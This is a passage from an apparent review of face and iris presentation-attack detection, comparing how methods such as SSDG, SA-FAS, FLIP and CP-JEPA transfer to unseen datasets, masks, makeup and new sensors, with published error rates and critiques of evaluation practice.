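When Cao and Ma made the detector reconstruct the colour image instead, the average HTER rose to 9.7%. This fits the idea that some colour information reflects how the dataset was collected rather than the attack. But when they gave the detector only greyscale images, the HTER rose further, to 12.3%. Colour seems to contain both useful evidence of attacks and traces of how the dataset was collected, so removing it completely does more harm than good. The background results show a similar mixture.

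### Shifted scores and lost separation

A high cross-dataset error can have two causes. The scores may shift, as in the earlier example of a new camera that halved every score, and a new threshold can correct this. Or the scores of real faces and attacks may overlap, so that no threshold can separate them.

A shortcut can cause either failure. Take the earlier example, but suppose that camera A took 90% of the attack images and 10% of the bona fide ones, and that grain appears equally often in attacks on both cameras. A network that makes the best use of both clues would give these bona fide probabilities:

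| Image | Attacks | Bona fide | Bona fide probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain visible, either camera | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| No grain, camera A | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| No grain, camera B | 20 | 900 | 98% |

With a threshold of 50%, this network misses 2% of the attacks in its own collection and rejects 10% of the real faces. On a new collection recorded entirely with camera A, every real face scores 36%, so the network rejects them all. It also rejects every attack, so its APCER is 0%, its BPCER is 100%, and its ACER is 50%. If the threshold is lowered to 20%, the network accepts every real face and still rejects the 80% of attacks with visible grain, which reduces the ACER to 10%.

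The network that had learned only the camera would also have an ACER of 50% on this collection. But it would give every image the same score, so changing the threshold would not help. The two networks would have the same ACER at the old threshold but different equal error rates, because researchers calculate the equal error rate with a new threshold for each test.

*Myope Models* reports equal error rates, which already allow for a score shift. The simpler face-only network has an equal error rate of 29.4% on Replay-Attack, so at least one of its two error rates is 29.4% or higher at any threshold. It has lost most of the separation between real faces and attacks that it had on ROSE-Youtu. The same type of network had an equal error rate of 0% on Replay-Attack after training on that dataset, so the images themselves are not too difficult.

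The DeepPixBiS results are harder to interpret because they use a threshold carried over from development images. An ACER of 47% or 50% could come from either failure. However, the detector trained on Replay-Attack had an ACER of 61.3% on CASIA-FASD. An ACER above 50% means that the detector accepted a larger share of attacks than of real faces, here by about 23 percentage points. A shift of well-separated scores cannot cause that, so at least part of the ranking must have reversed. This would happen if a feature linked to attacks in one dataset were linked to real faces in the other.

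For most of the other pairs, it is unknown how much of the error a new threshold would remove. Reporting the equal error rate next to the ACER for each pair would show this.

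## Can training on several datasets make face detectors transfer?

When a detector trains on several datasets, a shortcut that works in only one of them lowers the loss less than it would if the detector trained on that dataset alone. Researchers have therefore developed methods that train a detector on several datasets to prepare it for an unseen one. They call this domain generalisation and treat each dataset as a domain.

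### The leave-one-out test

The standard test uses four datasets: MSU-MFSD (M), CASIA-FASD (C), Replay-Attack (I, for the Idiap institute) and OULU-NPU (O). Researchers train on three and test on the fourth, repeating this until they have tested on each dataset once. "OCI→M" means training on O, C and I and testing on M. This gives four half total error rates (HTERs) and their mean. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* also includes a harder version with only two training datasets.

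Because none of the four contains masks, the test measures transfer only to new cameras, rooms, printers and displays.

### Making the datasets look alike

Shao, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to face attacks in *Multi-adversarial Discriminative Deep Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection*. They reasoned that prints and replays in a new dataset still involve paper and screens, so cues shared by all the training datasets should work there too. A cue found in only one dataset, such as a visible screen bezel, probably would not.

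Their method, MADDG, starts by training a separate network on each dataset. Each network's features separate attacks from live faces in its own dataset but also reflect that dataset's peculiarities. MADDG then trains a shared network, the generator, to produce features that resemble those of all three networks at once. For each dataset i, a small network called a discriminator estimates the probability that a set of features came from the generator and not from that dataset's own network. The loss is:

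Lᵢ = mean of ln Dᵢ(G(x)) + mean of ln[1 − Dᵢ(Mᵢ(xᵢ))]

Dᵢ is the discriminator's estimate, G(x) is the generator's output for an image from any of the datasets, and Mᵢ(xᵢ) is the output of dataset i's own network. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise Lᵢ and the generator to lower it, which is why the method is called adversarial. A perfect discriminator would give Lᵢ = 0. If the two kinds of features were indistinguishable, the discriminator's best estimate would always be 0.5, and Lᵢ would be 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39.

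Shared features are useful only if they still separate attacks from live faces, so MADDG adds a classification loss, a depth map target and a triplet loss. The triplet loss is needed because a printed photo of someone often looks more like that person's live face than another person's live face does. This loss pulls images with the same label together and pushes live and attack images apart, both within and across datasets.

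### Grouping only the live faces

In *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued that MADDG should not treat live faces and attacks alike. Live faces differ relatively little between datasets because they are all pictures of real people. Attacks vary with the instrument and how researchers recorded them, so forcing them into one group is difficult and may make classification worse on a new dataset.

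The SSDG method trains a discriminator to predict which dataset each live face came from, while changing the features to make it fail. This step uses no attack images. If the three datasets are equally common and the features contain no information about the dataset, the discriminator's cross-entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

A triplet loss then sorts the images into four groups: all live faces, and the attacks from each of the three datasets. For an image a, another image p from the same group and an image n from a different group, the loss is:

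L = ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1

Suppose a live face from OULU-NPU has a squared distance of 0.5 from a live face in CASIA-FASD but only 0.3 from a print. The loss is 0.3, and training lowers it by moving the live faces closer together and the print further away. This should produce a tight cluster of live faces with attacks scattered around it. Jia and colleagues expect a boundary around that cluster to exclude unfamiliar attacks too.

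"Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing" compared SSDG with a version that also groups all attacks together. With ResNet-18, the mean HTER was 11.3% for SSDG and 12.9% for the other version. The choice of network made a much bigger difference, as SSDG's mean HTER was 20.8% with a network based on MADDG's.

### Keeping the datasets apart

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing*, questioned whether detectors should discard dataset information. A network may learn to ignore the differences between its training datasets, but a new dataset can still differ from all of them. Mixing the datasets could also lead the network to learn sharpness as a cue, for example by comparing blurred live faces from one dataset with sharp attacks from another.

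Their method, SA-FAS, keeps six groups, the live faces and the attacks of each training dataset. For an image i and another image j from the same group, the separation loss is:

L = −ln [exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₜ / τ)]

Here z is an image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and τ is a fixed setting. The sum covers all the other images t in the training batch. The loss is low when an image is much more similar to its own group than to the other five.

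SA-FAS also trains one linear classifier for each dataset and gradually makes the three agree. After each training step, it mixes a little of the most different classifier into each one:

new βₑ = 0.995 × βₑ + 0.005 × β_farthest

βₑ is the list of weights that dataset e's classifier uses to separate live faces from attacks. As the three lists converge, the features have to change so that the same weights work for every dataset. Imagine a chart in which height represents image sharpness and attacks always lie to the right of live faces. One vertical line then separates the classes at every level of sharpness, including levels that no training dataset contained. This depends on the assumption that printing or replaying a face shifts its features in the same direction with any camera. Sun and colleagues make this assumption only for similar types of attack, and they studied only prints and replays.

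They also compared several training losses on the same network. Simply pooling the three datasets gave a mean HTER of 17.2%. A general adversarial method, which hides the dataset's identity, did no better, at 17.9%. Separation alone gave 17.0%, alignment alone 15.6%, and both together 14.3%.

### Describing the classes in words

Srivatsan, Naseer and Nandakumar (2023), in *FLIP*, started with CLIP, the pretrained network for images and captions. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into vectors that can be compared directly. FLIP uses six sentences for each class, such as "This is a real face" and "A printout shown to be a spoof face", and averages their vectors. If s_live and s_attack are the image's cosine similarities to the two averages, the probability that it shows a live face is:

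p = exp(s_live/τ) / [exp(s_live/τ) + exp(s_attack/τ)]

With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give the closer class a probability of 99.3%. Training adjusts both the image and text parts of CLIP using cross-entropy. The full version also trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of an image. It also trains the network to produce similar image–text scores when the copies are compared with different sentences for the same class.

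Srivatsan and colleagues expect transfer to improve because CLIP's features come partly from millions of web images, not just a few small face collections, and because the sentences are the same for every dataset. Language contributed less than the starting weights. The mean HTER was 6.0% for an earlier vision transformer, 3.5% for a version that used only CLIP's image network, and 3.0% for the full version.

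The table gives the published HTERs for the four methods on each held-out dataset.

| Method | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDG (2019) | 17.69% | 24.50% | 22.19% | 27.89% | 23.07% |
| SSDG (2020) | 7.38% | 10.44% | 11.71% | 15.61% | 11.29% |
| SA-FAS (2023) | 5.95% | 8.78% | 6.58% | 10.00% | 7.83% |
| FLIP (2023), also trained on CelebA-Spoof | 4.95% | 0.54% | 4.25% | 2.31% | 3.01% |

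FLIP trained on CelebA-Spoof as well as three other datasets, which added many more people to its training data, so its result can't be credited to those three datasets alone. A detector with a low average error can also still make many errors at a strict threshold. On MSU-MFSD, FLIP's true positive rate was only 74.7% when its false positive rate was 1%.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors mostly start with a large pretrained network. Many adapt it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

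W′ = W + BA

For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, B and A together might contain 12,288 trainable values, about 2% of the original number, so fewer values have to be learned from a small face dataset.

Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *DINOFAS*, applied LoRA to DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained on images. Like SSDG, their detector relies on live faces varying less than attacks. It learns one reference vector for live faces and measures each image's distance d from it, on a scale from 0 to 2. The losses are:

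live face: ln[1 + exp((d − 0.5) / 0.1)]

attack: 5 × ln[1 + exp((1.6 − d) / 0.1)]

The loss penalises live faces at large distances and attacks at small ones. Increasing a live face's distance from 0.3 to 0.8 raises its contribution to the loss from 0.13 to 3.05, while reducing an attack's distance from 1.8 to 1.2 raises its contribution from 0.63 to 20.1. At test time the distance is the attack score, so the detector does not need to recognise the type of attack. A second branch learns the attack types, but it cannot change the features used for the live-face decision. During training, another module mixes the visual style of images with the same label, which should make the features less dependent on a dataset's appearance.

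*Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* instead adds a prediction task. Its detector, CP-JEPA, first adapts CLIP with LoRA and ordinary cross-entropy. It then hides 59 of the 196 image patches and trains the network to predict their features from the visible ones. The targets come from a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the network that receives the whole image. The full loss is:

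L = L_class + L_predict + 0.5 × L_masked + 0.1 × L_consistent

L_predict is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and target features, averaged over the hidden patches. L_masked is the classification loss for the partly hidden image, and L_consistent penalises different decisions for the partly hidden and complete images. The prediction task also trains the features of each part of the face, whereas cross-entropy alone supervises only the final decision. The aim is to make the detector rely less on a few cues specific to one dataset.

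Both papers include a simpler version with LoRA and an ordinary classifier, which shows how much the new ideas add.

| Detector | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with LoRA | 13.33% | 11.85% | 8.87% | 9.34% | 10.85% |
| DINOFAS | 3.75% | 7.59% | 17.25% | 7.77% | 9.09% |
| CLIP with LoRA | 4.17% | 3.33% | 4.75% | 3.65% | 3.97% |
| CP-JEPA | 2.50% | 3.33% | 5.25% | 3.89% | 3.74% |
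| CP-JEPA, also trained on CelebA-Spoof | 3.33% | 0.74% | 2.88% | 2.43% | 2.35% |

DINOFAS lowered the mean error but nearly doubled the error on Replay-Attack. Removing or changing individual parts raised the mean to between 12.1% and 14.2%, worse than the simple classifier. The parts may work only in combination, or the full design may happen to suit the four targets, since Ibrahim and colleagues compared these options on those same targets.

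CP-JEPA's new losses lowered the mean HTER by only 0.23 points, and all of the improvement came from MSU-MFSD. FoundPAD, a 2025 detector, also combines CLIP, LoRA and an ordinary classifier, but its mean HTER was 10.6% with a network of the same size. Differences in training and testing between two versions of nearly the same method therefore mattered far more than the new losses.

*DBCF* (2026), which combines features from two pretrained networks, reports a mean of 3.71%, with all four errors below 5%. One of its branches alone is another example of uneven transfer, with an HTER of 2.7% on CASIA-FASD but 17.1% on Replay-Attack.

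### Choosing the best snapshot with the test answers

A network's weights change throughout training, so researchers must decide which saved version, or snapshot, to test. Sun and colleagues report that researchers usually publish results from the snapshot with the lowest error on the test set, a convention they trace to the SSDG paper. They followed it for the SA-FAS results in the first table. An operator could not choose a snapshot this way, because it requires labelled images from the new environment.

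Suppose the test error averages 15% across snapshots, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of 100 independent values would be about 7.5% on average, even if the detector never improved. Successive snapshots are not independent, so the real drop would be smaller.

To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues retrained SA-FAS and three rival methods with the same ResNet-18 network. The rivals included PatchNet and SSAN, a 2022 method that uses an adversarial loss. They averaged each method's error over the last ten epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives the mean HTER over the four targets.

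| Method | Snapshot with the lowest test error | Average of the last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SSDG | 11.3% | 20.5% |
| SSAN | 9.8% | 27.3% |
| PatchNet | 10.9% | 28.9% |
| SA-FAS | 7.8% | 14.1% |

The ranking also changed. PatchNet was slightly better than SSDG at its best snapshot but much worse at the end of training. Simple pooling, at 17.2%, also did better than all three rivals.

Averaging the last epochs may unfairly penalize a method that works best with less training, since a developer could stop earlier by checking held-out images from the training datasets. Sun and colleagues respond that such checks cannot identify the best snapshot for an unseen dataset. They are right, but a fair test needs only a selection rule that an operator could follow, and validation on the training datasets is one.

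*DIME* (2026) uses this rule. It pretrained a network on faces and, for each model in its own tests, chose both the snapshot and the threshold using only held-out images from the training datasets. The best version had a mean HTER of 5.43%. This is higher than CP-JEPA's 3.74%, but it is stronger evidence of transfer. It is also far below any of the last-epoch averages for ResNet-18, which suggests that much of the improvement since 2020 is real.

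For CP-JEPA, the researchers used labelled development images from the target dataset to choose among model snapshots. These images were separate from the final test images and did not update the weights, so this is a less serious problem than choosing on the test set, but the target still influenced which detector was selected. Ibrahim and colleagues set the DINOFAS threshold on a "validation split" without specifying whether that split came from the training datasets or the target. Neither the SSDG nor the SA-FAS paper explains how the threshold for HTER was chosen.

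### Four small targets

The four collections date from 2012 to 2017 and include 190 people in total. The smallest, MSU-MFSD, has 279 videos of 35 people, according to *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026). If each person is counted once, a detector that made no errors on all 35 could still have a true error rate of up to 8%.

A few videos can decide which method looks better. CP-JEPA's published errors on MSU-MFSD change in steps of about 0.42 points, which fits a test set of 40 live and 120 attack videos. In such a set, one wrongly rejected live video adds 1.25 points to the HTER and one accepted attack adds 0.42. The improvement from 4.17% to 2.50% could then come from two videos, one live and one attack. That improvement is the only reason CP-JEPA has a lower mean than the simpler version.

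Repeated use of the same four targets makes this worse. Researchers have compared designs on them since 2019 and are more likely to publish the ones that score well. Some of those designs will suit these particular collections by chance, even if nobody deliberately tunes a detector to them. Running each experiment several times, as Srivatsan and colleagues did with five random starts, reduces the effect of luck in a single training run but does not correct for selective publication.

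### One training dataset or three

Comparisons within one paper are easier to interpret because the network and the selection rule stay the same. CP-JEPA was also trained on each dataset separately, which directly tests whether training on several datasets helps.

| Held-out dataset | Worst single training dataset | Best single training dataset | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 20.0% | 8.3% | 2.5% |
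| CASIA-FASD | 13.0% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| Replay-Attack | 13.1% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| OULU-NPU | 20.1% | 10.8% | 3.9% |

Training on the other three datasets gave a clearly lower error than the best single dataset on MSU-MFSD and OULU-NPU, a slightly lower error on CASIA-FASD, and no improvement on Replay-Attack. Developers cannot know in advance which dataset will best match a new environment, so using all three also protects them from a bad choice. The mean error was 11.4% over the 12 single-dataset tests and 3.7% with three datasets. Three datasets contain more images as well as more variety, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

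Replay-Attack was the best single source for CP-JEPA on all three other targets, although DeepPixBiS had transferred worst after training on it.

Adding a third training dataset did not always help. When CP-JEPA was trained on only MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, its HTER on CASIA-FASD was 2.6%, and adding OULU-NPU raised it slightly to 3.3%. On OULU-NPU, adding CASIA-FASD reduced the HTER from 8.1% to 3.9%. An early version of SSDG trained on the same two datasets had HTERs of 31.9% on CASIA-FASD and 36.0% on OULU-NPU, so CP-JEPA needs much less variety in its training data.

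### Larger targets and broader tests

CelebA-Spoof is a harder target, with far more people and cameras. After training on OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD and MSU-MFSD, CP-JEPA accepted 11.3% of the attacks in CelebA-Spoof and rejected 10.2% of the live faces, for an HTER of 10.7%. Trained on the same three datasets, it had an HTER of 5.3% on Replay-Attack. The earlier methods in the comparison had errors of 13.7% to 29.7% on CelebA-Spoof, so detectors have improved on this target too, but the error is still well above the 3.7% average on the standard test. Labelled target images were again used to help choose the snapshot.

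Some researchers now do the reverse, training a detector on one dataset, CelebA-Spoof, and testing it on many others. *InstructFLIP* (2025) uses seven test datasets, the four standard ones and three others. Without the paper's added components, its detector had an HTER of 22.0% and a true positive rate of only 26.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) uses 11 test datasets, including some with three-dimensional masks.

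With more targets, one small collection has less influence on the average. Researchers also cannot train a different detector for each target in these tests, although they could still use target labels to choose a snapshot or threshold. CelebA-Spoof, the single training source, has its own shortcuts, such as the web origin of its live faces, so a poor result may partly reflect the limits of the dataset rather than the method.

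## How well are silicone masks and other unfamiliar face attacks detected?

The standard transfer tests contain only prints and screen replays. Attackers may also use masks, makeup or disguises that were not in a deployed detector's training data. Researchers measure how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar attacks by leaving one type of attack out of training and then testing on it.

### What a worn mask hides

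Unlike a print or replay, a silicone or resin mask is a solid object that the camera films directly. It produces no moiré, has real depth and moves with the wearer's head. The wearer's eyes are often visible and can blink. Checks for blinking, head movement and flatness are therefore of little use against these masks.

*Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (Ji et al., 2025) describes a detector that compares images with 21 text descriptions of attacks. Including one that mentions missing depth made the detector worse at recognising silicone masks.

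The remaining evidence of a mask is mostly in its surface. Skin has pores and fine lines, and some light scatters beneath it and comes out nearby. Mask materials scatter light differently, but an ordinary camera records this only as slight differences in texture and shading. A mask also hides the wearer's pulse signal, but lighting and poor video quality can interfere with measuring it, as Khan notes in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026). Other sensors can detect heat, or differences between materials that look alike in visible light.

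### The mask collections

| Collection | Year | People | Attacks | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DMAD | 2013 | 17 | Masks | Colour, depth |
| HKBU-MARs | 2016 | 35 | Two types of mask | Colour |
| WMCA | 2019 | 72 | Rigid, silicone and paper masks, mannequin heads, glasses, prints, replays | Colour, depth, near-infrared, thermal |
| SiW-M | 2019 | 493 | 13 types, including masks and makeup | Colour |
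| HQ-WMCA | 2020 | 51 | As WMCA, plus makeup, tattoos and wigs | As WMCA, plus short-wave infrared |
| HiFiMask | 2021 | 75 | Transparent, plaster and resin masks | Seven cameras, mostly phones |

3DMAD is too easy to show much about current detectors. George, Mostaani and colleagues (2019) note in *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* that local binary patterns, a hand-designed texture measure, had a half total error rate (HTER) of only about 1% on it, and that one neural network made no errors. HKBU-MARs added a second type of mask and varied lighting. Some researchers use a smaller version, V1+. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (2025), for example, trains on five of the people in V1+ and uses six more for development.

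George and colleagues introduced WMCA, a dataset of 1,679 ten-second recordings of real faces and more than 80 attack instruments. Silicone masks appear in 379 of the recordings. HQ-WMCA has 2,904 recordings, according to *Cross Modal Focal Loss for RGBD Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021). *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) reports that HQ-WMCA's sensors also have higher resolution and frame rates than WMCA's.

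HiFiMask is much larger, with 54,600 videos. It includes 25 people from each of three skin-tone groups, and some of its lighting can interfere with pulse measurement (*Contrastive Context-Aware Learning for 3D High-Fidelity Mask Face Presentation Attack Detection*, 2021). Its 225 masks were used in a competition that included unfamiliar conditions (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, *3D High-Fidelity Mask Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge*, 2021). The masks are made of three materials, none of them silicone, so results on HiFiMask don't show how well detectors catch silicone masks.

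### Leaving out one type of attack

Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues (2019) collected SiW-M for this kind of test in *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing*. They trained a detector on 12 of the 13 attack types and 80% of the real-face videos, then tested it on the remaining type and the other 20% of the real-face videos. They repeated this for each attack type.

Their deep tree network sorts images into groups before judging them. At each branching point, it calculates:

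φ(x) = (x − μ) · v

Here x is the list of features for an image, μ is the mean of such lists, and v is the direction in which the known attacks differ most. The image goes left if φ(x) is negative and right otherwise, and after three branchings it reaches one of eight classifiers. An unfamiliar attack should reach the classifier trained on the known attacks it most resembles. When the researchers left disguise glasses with fake eyes out of training, the average classification error rate (ACER) was 19.3% with this sorting and 26.6% with random sorting.

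SiW-M is no longer available for privacy reasons. *Multi-domain Learning for Updating Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2022) describes its replacement, SiW-Mv2, which has 785 videos of real faces and 915 of attacks, and adds an attack type that covers the mouth. The table compares the deep tree network's results on SiW-M with the results on SiW-Mv2 of CP-JEPA, the detector from *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*. Each row covers an attack type that was absent from the detector's training data.

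| Type left out | Deep tree network, attacks accepted | Deep tree network, real faces rejected | CP-JEPA, HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1.0% | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| Print | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Half mask | 0.7% | 29.3% | 0.2% |
| Silicone mask | 24.5% | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| Transparent mask | 58.6% | 13.4% | 2.9% |
| Paper mask | 0.5% | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| Mannequin head | 3.8% | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Makeup for concealment | 73.2% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
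| Makeup for impersonation | 13.2% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Cosmetic makeup | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.5% |
| Glasses with fake eyes | 17.0% | 21.5% | 11.6% |
| Paper glasses | 17.0% | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| Part of the face covered | 0.2% | 16.8% | 0.2% for eye and for mouth |
| Mean | 17.1% | 16.6% | 3.4% |

The deep tree network accepted 17.1% of attacks on average, but it accepted most of the transparent masks and concealing makeup. Without those two types, the average falls to 8.2%. The depth and pulse detector from 2018 accepted 38.3% on average, including all the concealing makeup. The comparison is unfair to the 2018 detector for prints and replays, because Liu and colleagues kept only the recordings it accepted.

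CP-JEPA's errors are also uneven across attack types. Seven of its 14 results are about 0.2%, while concealing makeup, glasses with fake eyes and replays together account for 71% of the total. The hardest attack types vary by network. In the same comparison, a larger CLIP network had an average HTER of 3.9% but reached 9.5% on prints, where CP-JEPA made almost no errors.

The HTER of 0.2% for silicone masks, down from 24.5% of attacks accepted, comes from a test too small to show that the problem is solved. A detector that rejected one of 261 real faces and accepted no attacks would have an HTER of 0.19%. Ji and colleagues' error rates for silicone masks on SiW-Mv2 change in steps of one seventeenth, which suggests that the collection has 17 such videos. A detector that caught all 17 could still have a true miss rate of up to 16%, even if the videos were independent. The collection also has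 17 paper mask videos, from six people.

The training data still contained other masks, recorded in similar surroundings, so these results apply to a new type of attack in a familiar setting. The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers again used labelled target data to choose CP-JEPA's snapshots for this test.

Khan's much smaller network had an HTER of 3.1% on SiW-Mv2 after training on all the attack types. This is close to CP-JEPA's 3.4% on unfamiliar types, but the networks are too different to conclude that leaving a type out of training does not increase the error.

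Concealing makeup has remained difficult for most detectors. *Hyperbolic Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023) lists an equal error rate of 43.5% on it for CDCN++, the central difference network, which averaged 11.9% across all attack types. Makeup leaves the shape, the movement and much of the skin real, so only small changes in texture and reflection distinguish it. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) presents a detector built for this problem, which had an equal error rate of 9.8% on the paper's own dataset, compared with 15.2% for George and Marcel's vision transformer.

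### Adding depth, infrared and heat

George and colleagues used WMCA to test whether more sensors help. Their network processes a 128 × 128 pixel image from each sensor with a copy of LightCNN, a face recognition network. The copies share their later layers, but each has its own early layers because edges and textures look different in each sensor's images. Each of the four copies produces 256 numbers, and two small final layers turn the combined 1,024 into one score.

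The table gives results for attack types that were also in the training data, but the individual masks and other objects were new. The researchers set each threshold to reject 1% of real faces in the development data.

| Input | Attacks accepted | Real faces rejected | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 65.7% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| Depth | 11.8% | 0.3% | 6.0% |
| Near-infrared | 5.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
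| Thermal | 3.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Greyscale, depth and near-infrared | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| All four | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Colour, with a different network (FASNet) | 17.2% | 5.7% | 11.4% |

The greyscale result makes ordinary cameras look weaker than they are. The test discarded colour, and the researchers did not adapt the network's early layers for greyscale images or tune it for single sensors. FASNet, which uses colour, is a fairer baseline. It had an ACER of 11.4%, still far higher than the error of the four sensors together.

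For unfamiliar attacks, George and colleagues report results only for all four sensors together:

| Type left out | Attacks accepted | Real faces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mannequin head | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Silicone mask | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Rigid mask | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Paper mask | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Print | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Replay | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Glasses | 84.3% | 0.0% |

An unfamiliar attack is easy to detect if it shares a feature with known attacks that at least one sensor can show. For example, prints and replays are both flat, so a network that has learned to detect one from its depth can detect the other. Disguise glasses are harder to detect because they leave most of the face uncovered and look much like real users' medical glasses to most of the sensors. The network accepted about 9% of them when it had trained on other glasses and 84% when it had not.

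Newer networks have reduced the advantage of extra sensors. Ji and colleagues' detector, which works from ordinary video frames, had a mean ACER of 4.2% on unfamiliar WMCA attacks, compared with 6.6% for the four-sensor network. The glasses attacks cause this difference. On the other six types, the four-sensor network had the lower mean, at 0.6% compared with 3.6%. The comparison is rough because Ji and colleagues divided the recordings differently.

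Ordinary phones have no thermal or short-wave infrared camera. The thermal camera used for WMCA was a consumer accessory that attaches to a phone. Some phones have depth and near-infrared sensors for unlocking the screen, but many do not, and a remote identity check has to work on both kinds of phone. Added sensors must also be aligned so that they all record the same part of the face at the same moment.

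### Learning only from real faces

Narayan and Patel (2024), in *Hyp-OC*, argue that developers cannot assume any knowledge of future attacks and should therefore train detectors only on real faces. In this approach, called one-class classification, the detector learns what real faces look like and treats anything sufficiently different as an attack, so in principle it needs no examples of a new mask.

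One way to detect unfamiliar attacks is to fit a statistical distribution to the features of real faces and reject images that are improbable under it. *Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing* (2024) describes another, in which a network learns to reconstruct real faces, so that a large difference between an image and its reconstruction indicates an attack. Narayan and Patel generate artificial attack features near those of real faces and train a classifier to separate the two.

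An unfamiliar camera or room also makes a real face look unusual, so the detector may reject it. Suppose a detector gives each image an abnormality score, the scores of real faces follow a normal distribution, and the threshold rejects the 1% of real faces with the highest scores. If a new camera raises every score by one standard deviation, the detector rejects 9% of real faces, and an increase of two standard deviations raises that to 37%.

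Ji and colleagues tested several one-class detectors on SiW-Mv2, training them on real faces from either SiW-Mv2 itself or WMCA. The table gives the mean ACER over the 14 attack types and includes two detectors trained on attacks for comparison.

| Detector | Attacks in training | Trained on SiW-Mv2 | Trained on WMCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyp-OC | None | 23.4% | 27.1% |
| OC-SCMNet | None | 28.2% | 26.2% |
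| Ji and colleagues | None | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| CoOp | Other types | Not tested | 30.0% |
| CP-JEPA | Other types | 3.4% | Not tested |

CoOp and the detector by Ji and colleagues both leave CLIP unchanged and learn only the text it compares with each image. Of these two, the one trained without attacks worked better on the new collection. But within SiW-Mv2, CP-JEPA had a much lower error than any one-class detector. Examples of other attacks can evidently help a network recognise a new type, provided it can adapt enough of its features to them. For a fair comparison across collections, CP-JEPA would also need to be trained on WMCA.

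One-class detectors rejected many real faces in these tests. OC-SCMNet, trained on WMCA, rejected 35.6% of real faces in SiW-Mv2 and still accepted 16.9% of attacks. It rejected 30.8% of real faces even after training on SiW-Mv2, so unfamiliar cameras explain only a small part of the problem. Ji and colleagues report that their own detector rejected 18.1% of real faces and accepted 19.6% of attacks. Those two labels may have been swapped, because the figures for individual attack types match the number of videos only if they were, but either way the detector rejected nearly one real face in five. By comparison, vendors had configured the products that Howard and colleagues tested to reject 1% of real faces.

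A more lenient threshold would admit more of these users, but also more attacks. After training on WMCA, Ji and colleagues' detector had a mean area under the curve of 82.7%, so it scored a randomly chosen attack as more genuine than a randomly chosen real face about 17% of the time. For concealing makeup, the area was 54.5%, barely better than guessing.

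## What happens when an iris detector meets a new sensor or a new kind of attack?

Iris detectors that make almost no errors on familiar data often accept most attacks of a type that was not in their training data. Images from a new source cause fewer errors, although hardly any tests change only the camera. Czajka and Bowyer wrote in 2018 that early work had addressed idealised versions of the problem and that researchers were starting to include unknown attacks.

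### Leaving out one type of attack

Boyd, Speth and colleagues merged 26 public collections and added about 150,000 new images in *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), published in a journal in 2023 as *Comprehensive Study in Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection*. New iris collections often include older ones, so 341,416 of the 800,206 images were duplicates. The researchers removed these because the same image could have ended up in both the training and the test data. Of the remaining 458,790 images, 399,053 are bona fide and 59,737 show attacks of seven types, from 277 images of artificial eyes to 27,372 of textured lenses.

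The researchers retrained four existing open-source detectors on these images, along with a new one of their own. The best was D-NetPAD, which uses DenseNet-121. When the training data included all seven types, it accepted 0.18% of attacks and rejected 0.06% of bona fide images at the threshold from its original paper.

Boyd and colleagues then left one attack type at a time out of training. They tested each detector on that type and on 5,331 bona fide images from the 2020 LivDet-Iris competition. They also removed closely related types from training so that the tested type would be truly unfamiliar. When testing on prints of eyes wearing textured lenses, for example, they removed all other prints and textured lenses too.

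| Type left out | D-NetPAD, attacks accepted | D-NetPAD, bona fide rejected | Ensemble, attacks accepted | Ensemble, bona fide rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured lenses | 99.8% | 0.7% | About 84% | 12.3% |
| Prints of textured lenses | 97.6% | 0.5% | 82.8% | 10.3% |
| Prints | 75.1% | 0.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| Post-mortem irises | About 43% | 0.6% | 11.7% | 15.7% |

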